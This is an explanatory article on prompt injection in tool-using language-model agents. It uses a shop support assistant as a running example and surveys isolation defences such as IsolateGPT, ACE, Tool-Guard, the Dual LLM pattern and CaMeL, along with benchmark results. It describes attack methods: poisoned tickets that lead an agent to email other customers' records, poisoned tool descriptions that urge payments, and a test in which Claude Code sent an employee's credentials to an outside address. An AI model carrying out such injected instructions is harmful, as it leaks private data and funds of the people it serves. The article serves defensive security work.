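# Isolating backend services to limit prompt injection in applications built on language models

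## What is prompt injection, and why isolate the services a model can call?

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The term dates from 2022, when most applications built on language models did little more than write replies, and a successful attack usually produced a bad reply. Developers have since connected models to backend services, which are systems behind the application that the model can cause to act, such as databases, mail senders, payment systems and code runners. Ariel Fogel contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses. In a talk reported by Poireault (2026) in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Fogel warned that a single injection can now set off a chain of real actions.

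Developers can try to make the model harder to mislead. They can also assume that someone will eventually mislead it, and arrange the services around it to limit the harm. Isolation is the general term for this second approach.

### From text to action

A language model only produces text. That text can affect a database or a bank account only if a programmer has written code that acts on it.

A support assistant for an online shop might have four tools, which let it read support tickets, read the order database, issue refunds and send mail. When a staff member asks it to handle a new ticket, the application assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the staff member's request and a description of each tool, and sends it to the model. The model can output ordinary text or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as an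 order number. If the output is a tool call, the application parses it and runs the matching function under its own credentials. It then adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the task is done. A model that makes tool calls in such a loop is an agent.

The application makes each of these calls with its own credentials. The order database receives a valid query from an authorized program, and nothing in the query shows which sentence in the prompt led to it. Everything the tools return, including the text of tickets, goes into the same prompt as the developer's instructions, and anyone with an email address can file a ticket.

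Suppose a ticket complains of a late parcel but also contains a passage, placed where a human reader would miss it, telling the assistant to look up other customers' orders and email the records to the attacker. A variant seeks a refund for goods that arrived in perfect condition. The attacker needs neither a stolen password nor a bug in the shop's software. In their survey of the field, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) say the basic failure here is that content returned by a tool is mistaken for a trusted instruction. They also warn that an agent can combine plausible calls into an unsafe sequence. The poisoned ticket is a fair example, since the assistant routinely looks up orders and sends email.

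An attack of this kind is an indirect injection, because the instructions arrive in content that the model reads while working rather than in the user's own message, as they do in a direct injection. Indirect injection is the greater worry for agents, partly because an attacker can reach many of them with little extra effort. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the report on testing published with the model, Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim, and expose every agent asked to summarise one of those inboxes.

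Untrusted text therefore includes anything an outsider could have written, such as web pages, emails, tickets and tool results. Vetting a tool doesn't ensure that the text it returns is safe. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account of the company's own agents, describes a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub. The connector can pass every malware check and still load a poisoned project description into the model's prompt.

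### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles an older problem with SQL, the language applications use to query databases. For years, many applications built queries by pasting user input into a string of SQL, so an attacker who typed SQL syntax into a web form could change what the query did. Parameterised queries fixed this. The programmer writes the query with placeholders for the input, and the database parses that template before the application's input fills the placeholders. The database then treats whatever the user typed as a value and never parses it as SQL.

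*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with two older vulnerabilities. In a buffer overflow, an attacker's data spills into memory that controls the program. In cross-site scripting, a user's input runs as code in another person's browser. Better recognition of malicious input was not enough to solve either problem, and engineers controlled both by structurally separating data from instructions.

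A language model has no place to separate instructions from data. It reads its prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token likely to come next. The central point of *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is that a database engine treats instructions and data differently, whereas inside a model there is only the next token. The shop's developer could put the ticket between markers and add a line telling the model to treat everything between them as data. That helps somewhat, but the markers are tokens too, and the attacker's sentences may influence the output more than the added line does. English has no equivalent of the SQL grammar that a parser can enforce before the input arrives, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever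 they appear.

Researchers have tried to create the boundary in other ways, such as training models to rank the developer's instructions above anything in the data, or running detectors over incoming text. These measures are worth having because they lower the rate of successful attacks, but they don't guarantee protection. Narisetty and colleagues recount how attackers who knew the defence they faced broke twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. They also quote OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

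David C instead compares prompt injection to the confused deputy problem, in which a less privileged party causes a program to use its greater privileges on that party's behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so organisations should treat injection as a risk that remains after every mitigation and should not use models for jobs where that risk is intolerable.

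The argument shows that no one can promise the model will always refuse. It provides very little information about how often the model will fail, and measured failure rates have fallen a long way.

### How much a misled assistant can do

Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage a misled model could do with the access it has. David C suggests estimating it by asking what the worst outcome would be if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools.

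To steal data through the support assistant, an attacker needs two services, one that holds private data and one that can send it outside the company. The ticket system and the order database both hold private data, but only the mail sender can send it out. Each of the two is therefore dangerous in combination with the mail sender, and removing the mail sender would eliminate both combinations.

The number of pairs can grow without anybody noticing. If the refund tool accepts a free-text note that appears on the customer's receipt, it can also send data out, and the two pairs become four even though nobody has added a tool. Giving the assistant the staff calendar as well makes six. In general, *m* services that hold private data and *n* that can send it out make *m* × *n* pairs, so each new outward channel adds a way for data to leave every private store.

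Counting pairs is a crude measure because it ignores how much each pair can leak. A database tool that returns any order on request exposes every customer. Restricting it to the orders of the person who filed the ticket limits the exposure to one customer, who already knows what they bought. The count also misses harm that needs no private data, such as a fraudulent refund, which requires only a poisoned ticket and a payment tool.

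The developer Simon Willison called the combination of private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside the "lethal trifecta". According to Poireault, Fogel described it as a helpful heuristic for limiting the damage from an attack, but cautioned that research had already shown attacks working with only two of the three present.

### Probability and damage

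The risk from an injected agent depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards are steadily making failures less likely, while the possible damage grows with every increase in capability and access. Its engineers write that a year earlier they would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine at the company.

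Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt in Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark built by the security testing firm Gray Swan. The success rate was around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what the model does.

A single poisoned ticket with a 0.1% chance of working will almost certainly fail, but an attacker can file many. If each of a thousand tickets had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and someone should notice a thousand strange tickets at one shop. An attacker might avoid notice by spreading them over a thousand shops.

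Newer models do better, though they are now tested on a different benchmark. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said it had retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models were scoring at or near the maximum. The replacement, which Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several model developers, tests indirect injections meant to cause irreversible harm, such as data theft or unintended payments. On the first version, which had 28 scenarios, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within fifteen attempts.

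By September Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the figures for the same Opus 5 model rose to 0.4% and 4.8%. Such rates evidently depend partly on which attacks are used. On the larger set, Anthropic reported 0.1% and 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. The most robust model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within fifteen attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. The comparison between companies is loose because Gray Swan tested the other models through their public interfaces, with whatever safeguards those included. Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

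A harsher test in the Fable 5.1 card produced very different results. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker for longer than before and on a wider range of attacks, and let it practise on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. The attacker then had 200 tries at each scenario. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Adding probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, cut its success rate to 12.80% of attempts, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Anthropic considers the test highly permissive, which seems fair, because few real attackers can practise against the exact system they plan to attack, and every failed attempt raises their chance of being discovered.

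When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer in its place. All of the stronger attacker's successes came when the older model answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A developer who picks a model for its score may therefore be relying on a different model for part of the traffic.

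So the same product in the same month has a failure rate of 0.1% or 57%, depending on who is attacking and how long they have prepared. The shop can't control that, but it can control whether the assistant can read every customer's orders and whether it can send mail to any address. Limits on that access hold however good the attacker is.

In February 2026, during a controlled internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee a prompt to run, in a message that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. The employee pasted the prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of the prompt read like routine setup, but one step asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

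This was a direct injection, although the user was the victim. The model-level defences did not detect it because they are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, and the user had apparently asked for every step. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have carried them out too. A more robust model would not obviously have helped, since robustness is supposed to protect obedience to the user. Anthropic judged that only limits on the environment would have worked. A rule on outgoing traffic would have blocked the transmission whatever the reason for it, and a file system boundary would have kept the credentials out of reach.

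After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's internal chat to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat. The team added a marker string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Limits of this kind also don't require anyone to predict what will go wrong. Credentials that never enter the agent's environment cannot leak from it, whether through an outside attacker, a careless user or a model that takes an unexpected route to its goal.

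### Least privilege, the reference monitor and Biba's rule

The ideas behind isolation are much older than language models. Narisetty and colleagues sort current designs by the principles each design borrows from 1970s computer security. A few of those principles are enough to understand most of the field.

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task needs. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries doesn't need the refund tool, so it shouldn't have it. The principle also limits what each tool can do. Anthropic observes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can write to live systems. However, read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, and both of the dangerous pairs in the support assistant begin with a read.

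A reference monitor is a check between a program and the resources it uses. Every access must pass through the monitor, the program must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. For the support assistant, it could be a few lines of ordinary code that sit between the model's tool call and the payment service and reject any refund larger than the price of the order. The code never reads the ticket, so nothing written there can make it approve a larger refund. A second language model would be a poor substitute because nobody can verify it in the way a reference monitor requires, and it is also open to prompt injection.

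Biba's rule, which comes from Biba's 1970s model of data integrity, bars a process that has read low-trust data from authorising high-trust actions. In an agent, reading untrusted text lowers the trust level of the whole session, and from then on the application refuses consequential calls. Once the assistant has opened the poisoned ticket, it can no longer carry out the consequential actions requested in it.

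Unfortunately, the assistant also can no longer do its job, which is to read tickets from strangers and then send mail and issue refunds. Biba's rule, applied strictly, would make the product unusable. In the version that Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents, only an endorsement from a trusted channel can restore a higher integrity level, for instance when a staff member approves the refund.

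David C quotes with approval a milder version from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. This works rather well for the shop. A customer may see their own orders, receive mail at their own address, and request a refund but not grant one. An assistant held to the same rights after opening a ticket can still answer most questions and pass refund requests on to staff. Both dangerous pairs remain, but an attacker can now use them only to obtain their own data.

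All of this depends on knowing whose text the model has read. Designs that track trust generally treat the user's own words as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues identify this assumption as a weakness, because a user can be tricked into pasting in somebody else's text, which is how the February prompt got in. Biba's rule would have let it through because the attacker's instructions would have carried the employee's level of trust. Least privilege would have stopped it if whoever set up the coding session had asked whether the session needed to open the cloud credentials.

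## How can the services behind a model be kept apart from one another?

A shop could run its ticket system, order database, payment service and mail sender on four separate servers, each with its own password. Its support assistant would still connect them, because the descriptions and results of all four services go into one prompt. A sentence in a ticket can therefore change a query to the order database, even though the ticket system and the database have no network link between them.

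Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare the way an agent uses tools with the way a computer runs programs. When one script starts several programs, the operating system gives each its own memory, and they exchange data only through explicit channels such as pipes and files. Pirch and colleagues looked for an equivalent in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, and three similar agents. All four put trusted and untrusted data into a shared context, and none isolated its tools from one another. One of them, NemoClaw, runs the whole agent inside a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach on the computer, but the tools inside still share a prompt.

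A malicious tool can also use the shared prompt to steal data from other tools. In LangChain and LlamaIndex, two common frameworks for building agents, a tool can't read another tool's results directly. But the model fills in the arguments of each call, and *Les Dissonances* (2025) demonstrates that an attacker can write the descriptions of a tool and its arguments so that the model passes it other tools' results.

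The obvious remedy is to give each service its own model context and to control what passes between them.

### A hub with separate environments

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) based IsolateGPT, which they first posted as SecGPT, on web browsers, which run different sites in separate processes so that one site can't read another's data. An "app" in their system is a service together with the description that tells a model how to use it. Each app runs in a "spoke", a separate process with its own instance of a language model and its own memory. The operating system restricts what the process may do, and the app may contact only its own internet domain.

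A central hub receives the user's requests. Its planner, a language model, selects the apps each request needs, based on the request and the descriptions of the installed apps. Its memory holds past conversations from all the apps. Its operator, which is ordinary code, starts the spokes and carries messages. Each spoke also has its own operator, written in ordinary code, so no language model sends messages directly to another.

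Suppose the shop rebuilds its assistant this way, with one spoke each for tickets, orders, refunds and mail. A staff member asks it to handle a new ticket. The hub's planner picks the ticket app and lists the order database and the mail sender as probably needed too. The hub starts the ticket spoke, whose model opens the poisoned ticket and follows the hidden instructions.

That model has no orders in its prompt and no tool for sending mail. It has only a general list of functions that the platform supports, such as looking up an order, and the list doesn't show which apps are installed. To use a function, the spoke's operator sends its name to the hub. The hub returns the formats for the request and the answer, along with a temporary identifier that stands in for the other app's name. The spoke fills in the request, the hub relays it to the order spoke, and the answer comes back by the same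 route. The operators drop any message that doesn't fit the format.

Narrow message formats give the most protection, since a date or an order number leaves no room for instructions. Wu and colleagues know of no foolproof way to detect malicious instructions in free text, such as the body of an email, so they have the user screen those messages.

The user therefore gets many permission requests. A single exchange between two spokes needs three approvals: for the initial request for a function, the message itself and the answer. The hub also asks for permission before it gives a spoke data from its memory and before an app sends data to a remote server, and an app needs consent for any irreversible action, such as sending mail or making a purchase. Users can grant permission once, for a session or, except for irreversible actions, permanently. If a request was not part of the hub's plan, the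 dialogue includes a warning.

### What isolation stopped in testing

Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with a system that had the same features but no isolation, running both on GPT-4. They took 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark of indirect injections, and added 544 aimed at data in the system's memory. Of these 1,598 attacks, 20.2% succeeded against the system without isolation. Attacks that used one app to steal another's data succeeded most often, about a third of the time.

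In IsolateGPT, an attack that tries to reach another app or the hub's data triggers a permission dialogue. This happened in 7.6% of cases, and every dialogue carried a warning. A user who approved every request would have let through at most those 7.6%. A careful user would presumably have stopped nearly all of them, but Wu and colleagues did not measure how people respond, and they assume in their instructions for repeating the case studies that users refuse when warned.

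The warnings would be less reliable at the shop. In InjecAgent, a user's request calls for one tool and the injection tries to trigger others, so the hub's plan would not normally include the attacker's tools. The shop's attacker wants an order lookup and an email, which are both normal steps in handling a ticket. The staff member would see the usual dialogue for a routine step and would have to notice that the order number belonged to a different customer, or that the address was wrong.

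The hub still helps the shop a good deal. If the order app accepts only one order number per request, a misled ticket model can't request the whole customer table, and a person has to approve each record it receives. A refund request in the middle of a question about delivery times would trigger the warning. The hidden instructions stay in the ticket spoke unless somebody approves a message that contains them.

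Isolation gives no further protection once a person approves a transfer. If the staff member agrees to send an order summary to an address in the ticket, the mail spoke will send it. Some people will agree because they have clicked through a dozen similar dialogues that morning. Staff also have no reason to refuse a false refund claim, because the order is real, the amount is right and the customer is asking for a refund.

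Wu and colleagues also put attacks that stay within one app out of scope. This matters because many real services do several jobs. If the ticket system can post replies as well as read tickets, one spoke holds the attacker's text, other customers' complaints and a way to send them out. An email account poses the same problem. Consent for irreversible actions would still apply, but isolation between spokes would not help. To benefit from that isolation, a developer has to split such a service into smaller apps, for example one that reads tickets and another that posts replies.

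Isolation has some benefits even without an attacker. In one case study, a user gave a medical booking app personal details, including recent heart surgery, and later asked for a flight to Paris. The ordinary system passed the medical history to the travel app, whose description vaguely called for personal information. IsolateGPT prompted the user for permission before sharing the data. The user refused and then had to enter the passenger details by hand.

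### What isolation cost

Isolation barely reduced correctness on tasks taken from LangChain's benchmarks. Both systems completed every task that used one app or several independent ones, and both scored 95% on tasks that required apps to exchange data. The tasks were fairly artificial. In one set, the system had to type out a given string using a separate app for each letter of the alphabet.

Isolation did slow things down. The times below are averages from Wu and colleagues.

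| Type of request | Number tested | Without isolation | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several independent apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several apps exchanging data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the overhead was under 30% for about three-quarters of the requests, but 62 of the 103 requests used one app or none. Isolation is useful for requests that use several apps, and those took about twice as long. Most of the extra time went on planning inside the spokes, where each model considers every function the platform offers. In a sample of a tenth of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

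The researchers set the system to grant every permission automatically during these measurements, so the times exclude how long a staff member would spend reading the permission dialogues, which could easily be longer than the computation. But the times do include starting every spoke from nothing, and a system in regular use would keep its spokes running. The model was also old and slow, so both the delays and the 20.2% attack rate would probably be lower with a current one.

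### The hub becomes a shared context

The results from separate spokes still have to be combined. If a user wants the cheaper of two taxi fares, something has to compare them. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) found in *ACE* that IsolateGPT does this with a language model in the hub's execution manager. The model reads each app's raw output, then decides which app to start next and what to tell the user. An injection in one app's output can therefore affect how the model treats another app, which the spokes were meant to prevent.

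Li and colleagues demonstrated this with two fictional taxi apps, one of them malicious. In one attack, the malicious app's output led the hub to report an inflated fare for the honest app. Wu and colleagues had reported that isolation defeated a similar fraud, but in their test the malicious app tried to alter its competitor directly. In Li and colleagues' attack, the instructions were inside an answer that the hub had requested. In another of their attacks, the output caused the hub to stop early, so the user got a vague message about a technical problem and no fare from the honest app.

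The remaining attack happened before any app ran. The hub's planner trusts app descriptions, and a malicious description caused it to leave the competitor out of the plan. The user received one fare and could not have known that another was available.

All three share one flaw, which is that a model with authority over several apps reads text that one of those apps supplied. Either the text has to stay out of that model's prompt, or the model has to finish its decisions before the text arrives. Stronger isolation between the spokes would not have helped.

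### Planning before anything untrusted arrives

Li and colleagues chose to have the model finish first. Their design, ACE, stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, after its three stages.

The abstract planner is a language model that receives only the user's request, with no information about which apps are installed. It invents the apps that the request seems to need, giving each a name, a description and the types of its inputs and outputs, and then writes a short program that calls them. To summarise a file, for example, it might invent a document loader and a text summariser, and write a program that passes the loader's output to the summariser. The program is in a restricted form of Python that allows branches and simple loops, and no steps can be added to it later.

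The concrete planner then finds an installed app to match each invented one. It first narrows the candidates by scoring how similar their descriptions are to those of the invented apps. A language model then judges each pairing of an invented app with an installed app separately, so the description of one taxi app can't bias the model against another. The model also writes code to convert between the paired apps' formats. If several combinations would work, ACE prefers one whose required privileges are a strict subset of another's.

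Before anything runs, ACE checks where the data in the program will go. Labels can be sets of categories, such as financial, medical and personal. If the inputs to an app carry the labels L₁, …, Lₙ and the app has clearance C, the check requires

L₁ ∪ … ∪ Lₙ ⊆ C.

ACE refuses to run a program that loads bank details with the label {financial} and passes them to a mail sender with the clearance {personal}. An app's output gets the app's whole clearance as its label, because the app could have mixed in anything it is allowed to hold. A loop might send out a variable and then load bank details into it, which would leak them on the second pass, so the checker goes through the loop repeatedly until the labels stop changing.

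Finally, ACE runs the program in one container and each app in its own, and a trusted orchestrator carries and checks all messages between them. To counter the attacks on the hub, ACE treats an app's output as a value of the declared type and doesn't put it into the prompt of a planning model. Two fares, for example, arrive as numbers that ordinary code can compare. The malicious app can still report a false fare, but it can't change the other app's fare.

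On all 1,054 InjecAgent cases, ACE never called an app that the attacker wanted it to call. The design more or less guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the program works as intended. The share of tasks completed is more informative. ACE completed 75.2% with GPT-4o as the abstract planner and o3-mini as the concrete one. The figure ranged from 47.2% for GPT-4o to 67.8% for Qwen 2.5 when a single model filled both roles. Most failures came from matching, where even the best pair of models found the right installed app only 82.1% of the time.

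Harder tasks expose this weakness. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) built a planner that can work either with the installed tools in view or abstractly, as ACE does, and tested both modes on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, chat, travel and banking tasks. Without further restrictions, the planner completed 53.0% of tasks when it could see the tools and 14.1% when it could not. In the abstract mode, the planner had to guess what the tools looked like, and about three-quarters of runs ended because the system couldn't match an invented tool to a real one. No travel task succeeded in this mode. The test used a small model and did not run ACE itself, and the system gave up at the first failure, so a better matcher might recover much of the loss.

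The security gain in that test was tiny, from 0.4% of attacks succeeding to none. But the attacks were in tool results, and both versions of the planner finish before any result arrives. Girrens and Wang did not test poisoned descriptions, which abstract planning is supposed to protect against.

At the shop, ACE would suit a routine whose steps are known in advance, such as reading a ticket, looking up the order and replying to the customer. The poisoned ticket couldn't add a refund or a second email, but it could still supply the wrong order number, which the program would look up. Girrens and Wang point out that a fixed plan can pass values chosen by an attacker to a sensitive tool, and give the example of an invoice with the attacker's bank account on it. The check on labels wouldn't necessarily help, because the mail sender needs clearance for order data to do its job, and a "personal"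 label doesn't distinguish one customer's data from another's. For this reason, CaMeL, a design that separates the model that reads untrusted text from the model that plans, tracks where individual values came from.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

Tool descriptions often come from third parties, though developers tend to treat them as part of their own program. Suppose the shop adds a parcel tracker that a courier company provides through an MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to models through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The courier writes the tracker's description, and the shop's application copies it into the prompt alongside the developer's instructions.

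*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) classes malicious instructions in tool descriptions as a form of indirect prompt injection called "tool poisoning". A poisoned description is in the model's context from the start, unlike a poisoned ticket, which has no effect until the assistant opens it. Jing and colleagues point out that such a description can bias the model's choice of tools before any tool has returned anything.

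A poisoned tool can mislead the assistant without being used. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned about 40% of the tools in AgentDojo, choosing ones that agents rarely call. They added text telling the model to take some other action first, such as sending money through the legitimate banking tool. The attack succeeded less often against five existing defences, including a filter for irrelevant tools and two systems that restrict tool calls, but its success rate remained relatively high.

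Their own defence, Tool-Guard, gives the planner real tool descriptions, but not always all of them at once. It keeps two lists of tools, and every tool starts on the main list. Before the application carries out a call, a language model checks whether the call is a sensible next step towards what the user wanted, and whether its arguments, such as a recipient's address, come from the user's request or from an earlier tool result. It makes both checks without being given any tool descriptions.

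If a call fails the check, Tool-Guard moves the tool that the planner tried to use to the other list. From then on, it queries the planner twice at each step, once with each list of descriptions, and takes whichever usable call comes back. For example, the parcel tracker's description might contain an instruction to email order details to a stranger before tracking anything. The call to the mail sender fails the check, so Tool-Guard moves the mail sender to the other list, even though that tool is harmless. The planner can then call it without the tracker's description in its context. The shop can still email its customers, and nobody has to work out which description was poisoned.

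With GPT-4o-mini as the planner, poisoned descriptions succeeded in 10.3% of AgentDojo tasks without a defence and in none with Tool-Guard. Shi and colleagues then used two automated methods to rewrite the descriptions until they got past the checks. The more effective method raised the success rate to 15.5% without the defence and 2.1% with it. These percentages represent few tasks, as 2.1% is two of 97. Over five runs on each of three models, the average success rate against Tool-Guard was between 0.4% and 1.5%.

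In "isolated planning", the separate lists let the agent continue its work after the checks block a bad call, though the name suggests that the isolation itself stops attacks. When Shi and colleagues removed the lists and kept only the checks, the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o stayed at 2.1%. But the share of tasks completed fell from 58.8% to 26.8% under attack, and from 72.2% to 55.7% without an attack.

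Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long. The average banking task went from 4 seconds to nearly 15. That is slow for a customer chat but probably acceptable for an assistant working through a queue of tickets.

Its checks are still judgements by a language model, so they fall short of a reference monitor. The check on arguments also accepts anything that appeared in an earlier tool result. An attacker who controlled the parcel tracker's description and could also file a ticket could put the stranger's address in the ticket. The address would then have an origin that the check accepts, and only the other check could stop the attack.

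A poisoned tool may also be the one that a request calls for. If a customer asks where a parcel is, the parcel tracker should run and receive the order number and perhaps the delivery address. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking every call against a certified version of the user's request. It acknowledges that this check may not detect an authorised tool that fits the request but whose code deceives the user. For such tools, it recommends signed descriptions, records of where a tool came from, sandboxing and monitoring of what the tool does.

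## How can untrusted text be kept from choosing which service is called?

ACE protects the choice of services by finishing its plan before any app returns a result. This relies on the older, simpler idea that a model can't take instructions from untrusted text it never reads. Willison (2023) turned this idea into a design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, and several later systems build on that design.

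### Two models and a controller

Willison's pattern uses two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, because Willison assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. The controller between them is ordinary code that runs the tools and stores their results under names such as VAR1.

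Suppose a staff member at the shop asks for a summary of the newest ticket. The privileged model requests the ticket, and the controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller inserts the ticket's text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the answer as VAR2 and reports that VAR2 is ready. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name VAR2, and the controller fills in the summary when it displays the reply. Instructions hidden in the ticket can ruin the summary, but they can't trigger a refund, because the privileged model, which can issue refunds, receives only the variable names.

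Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list, such as "delivery", "refund" or "other". The controller can then pass on the answer after checking that it is on the list.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It takes a lot of work to build, makes the assistant clumsier to use, and fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. Some developers have since relaxed the rule. In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, the quarantined model in the "dual-LLM" defence writes a summary that the privileged model reads. A summary can repeat an instruction, so this version relies on the quarantined model to leave out an attack it has read.

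### What separation achieved in OpenClaw

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested a relaxed split of this kind. Their attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people wrote emails meant to make a mail assistant send an unauthorised message. They took the entries that had succeeded in the contest's first phase and removed duplicates, which left 22,899 attacks. When they ran all of these against a single OpenClaw agent that used GPT-5 mini and could both read and send mail, 649 (2.83%) worked.

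They then tried those 649 attacks on agents with two changes, separately and together. The first split the work between a reader, which could open emails and store a summary but not send anything, and an actor, which could send mail but received only the reader's summary. The second replaced free-form summaries with a structured message with fields for the sender, subject, body summary and any action items.

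| Arrangement | Successful attacks | Share of the 649 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, structured messages | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, free-form summaries | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, structured messages | 0 | 0% |

When structured messages were the only defense, they worked least well against attempts to steal budget figures, 28.3% of which still succeeded. The agent that filled in the fields also had access to the mail tool, so an attacker who manipulated the agent could get it to use that tool.

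Cheng and Tsao tested the split on 649 attacks that had already succeeded against a single agent. This makes the effect easy to see, since the single agent resisted 97% of the full set on its own, but it also fixes the starting success rate at 100%. Models vary from run to run, so some of the 649 would probably have failed against the same single agent a second time, and Cheng and Tsao report no second run. Luck can't explain most of the fall in successful attacks, because 92 kept working when only the message format changed. Cheng and Tsao also scale the two-agent result to 0.009% of the full set, which assumes that none of the other 22,250 attacks would have worked against two agents.

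The bigger gap is that the contestants wrote these attacks for a single model that both read the mail and could act on it, not for two agents. An attacker who knew about the split would write text for the reader to copy into its summary, worded in a way that might influence what the actor does. Injected content already reached the summaries in 63.7% of cases under the full design. Cheng and Tsao had set the filter that looked for this content to record it but not block it.

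Cheng and Tsao conclude that the defence holds however convincing the injected text is. That is true of the reader, which has no mail tool to misuse. But the actor was still a model reading text that an attacker had influenced, and it twice did what the attacker wanted. They also don't report how many legitimate tasks the separated agents completed.

### CaMeL tracks the values as well as the plan

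Like ACE, Willison's stricter pattern still lets an attacker supply the values that a planned call uses. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recounts an example from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, so the assistant sends the document there.

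CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2025, closes this gap by controlling the arguments of each call as well as the choice of tool. It keeps the two models but replaces the controller with an interpreter for a restricted form of Python.

The privileged model writes a complete program for the task from the user's request alone. The program can branch and loop, and it can call the quarantined model as a function that takes text and returns a value of a declared type, such as an email address. The interpreter then runs the program and makes the tool calls.

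As it runs, the interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities in CaMeL, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that these tags record where a value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function written in advance. The function receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A system can also ask the user to approve a call that the policy would not allow by itself.

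At the shop, a staff member might ask the assistant to tell the customer who filed ticket 4821 where their parcel is. The privileged model could write this program:

```
ticket = read_ticket(4821)
number = ask_quarantined("Which order is this about?", ticket, type=integer)
order  = get_order(number)
reply  = ask_quarantined("Say where the parcel is.", ticket, order, type=text)
send_mail(to=ticket.sender, body=reply)
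```

As in ACE, the hidden instructions in the ticket can't add a call, but they can make the quarantined model return the number of an order placed by another customer, Ben. ACE's labels would not have kept Ben's details from the attacker. In CaMeL, the ticket's tag lists the staff and the attacker as permitted readers, while the order's tag lists the staff and Ben. The reply draws on both, so only people on both lists may read it:

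{staff, attacker} ∩ {staff, Ben} = {staff}.

A policy that lets the assistant mail only permitted readers blocks the reply to the attacker. If the ticket concerns the customer's own order, the customer is on both lists, so the mail is sent.

The program takes the recipient from the sender field that the mail server recorded. If it had extracted an address from the body of the ticket, that address would carry the ticket's tag, and a policy requiring a trusted recipient would stop the call or refer it to the staff member.

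Plans that branch on untrusted text are harder to protect. Suppose the program issues a refund if the quarantined model finds that the ticket reports damage. The order number could come from the staff member's request and the amount from the order database, so every argument of the refund call would have a trusted origin. The ticket's text would still have determined whether the refund was issued. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, uses a branching plan to show that tags that track data flow but not control flow are not always enough.

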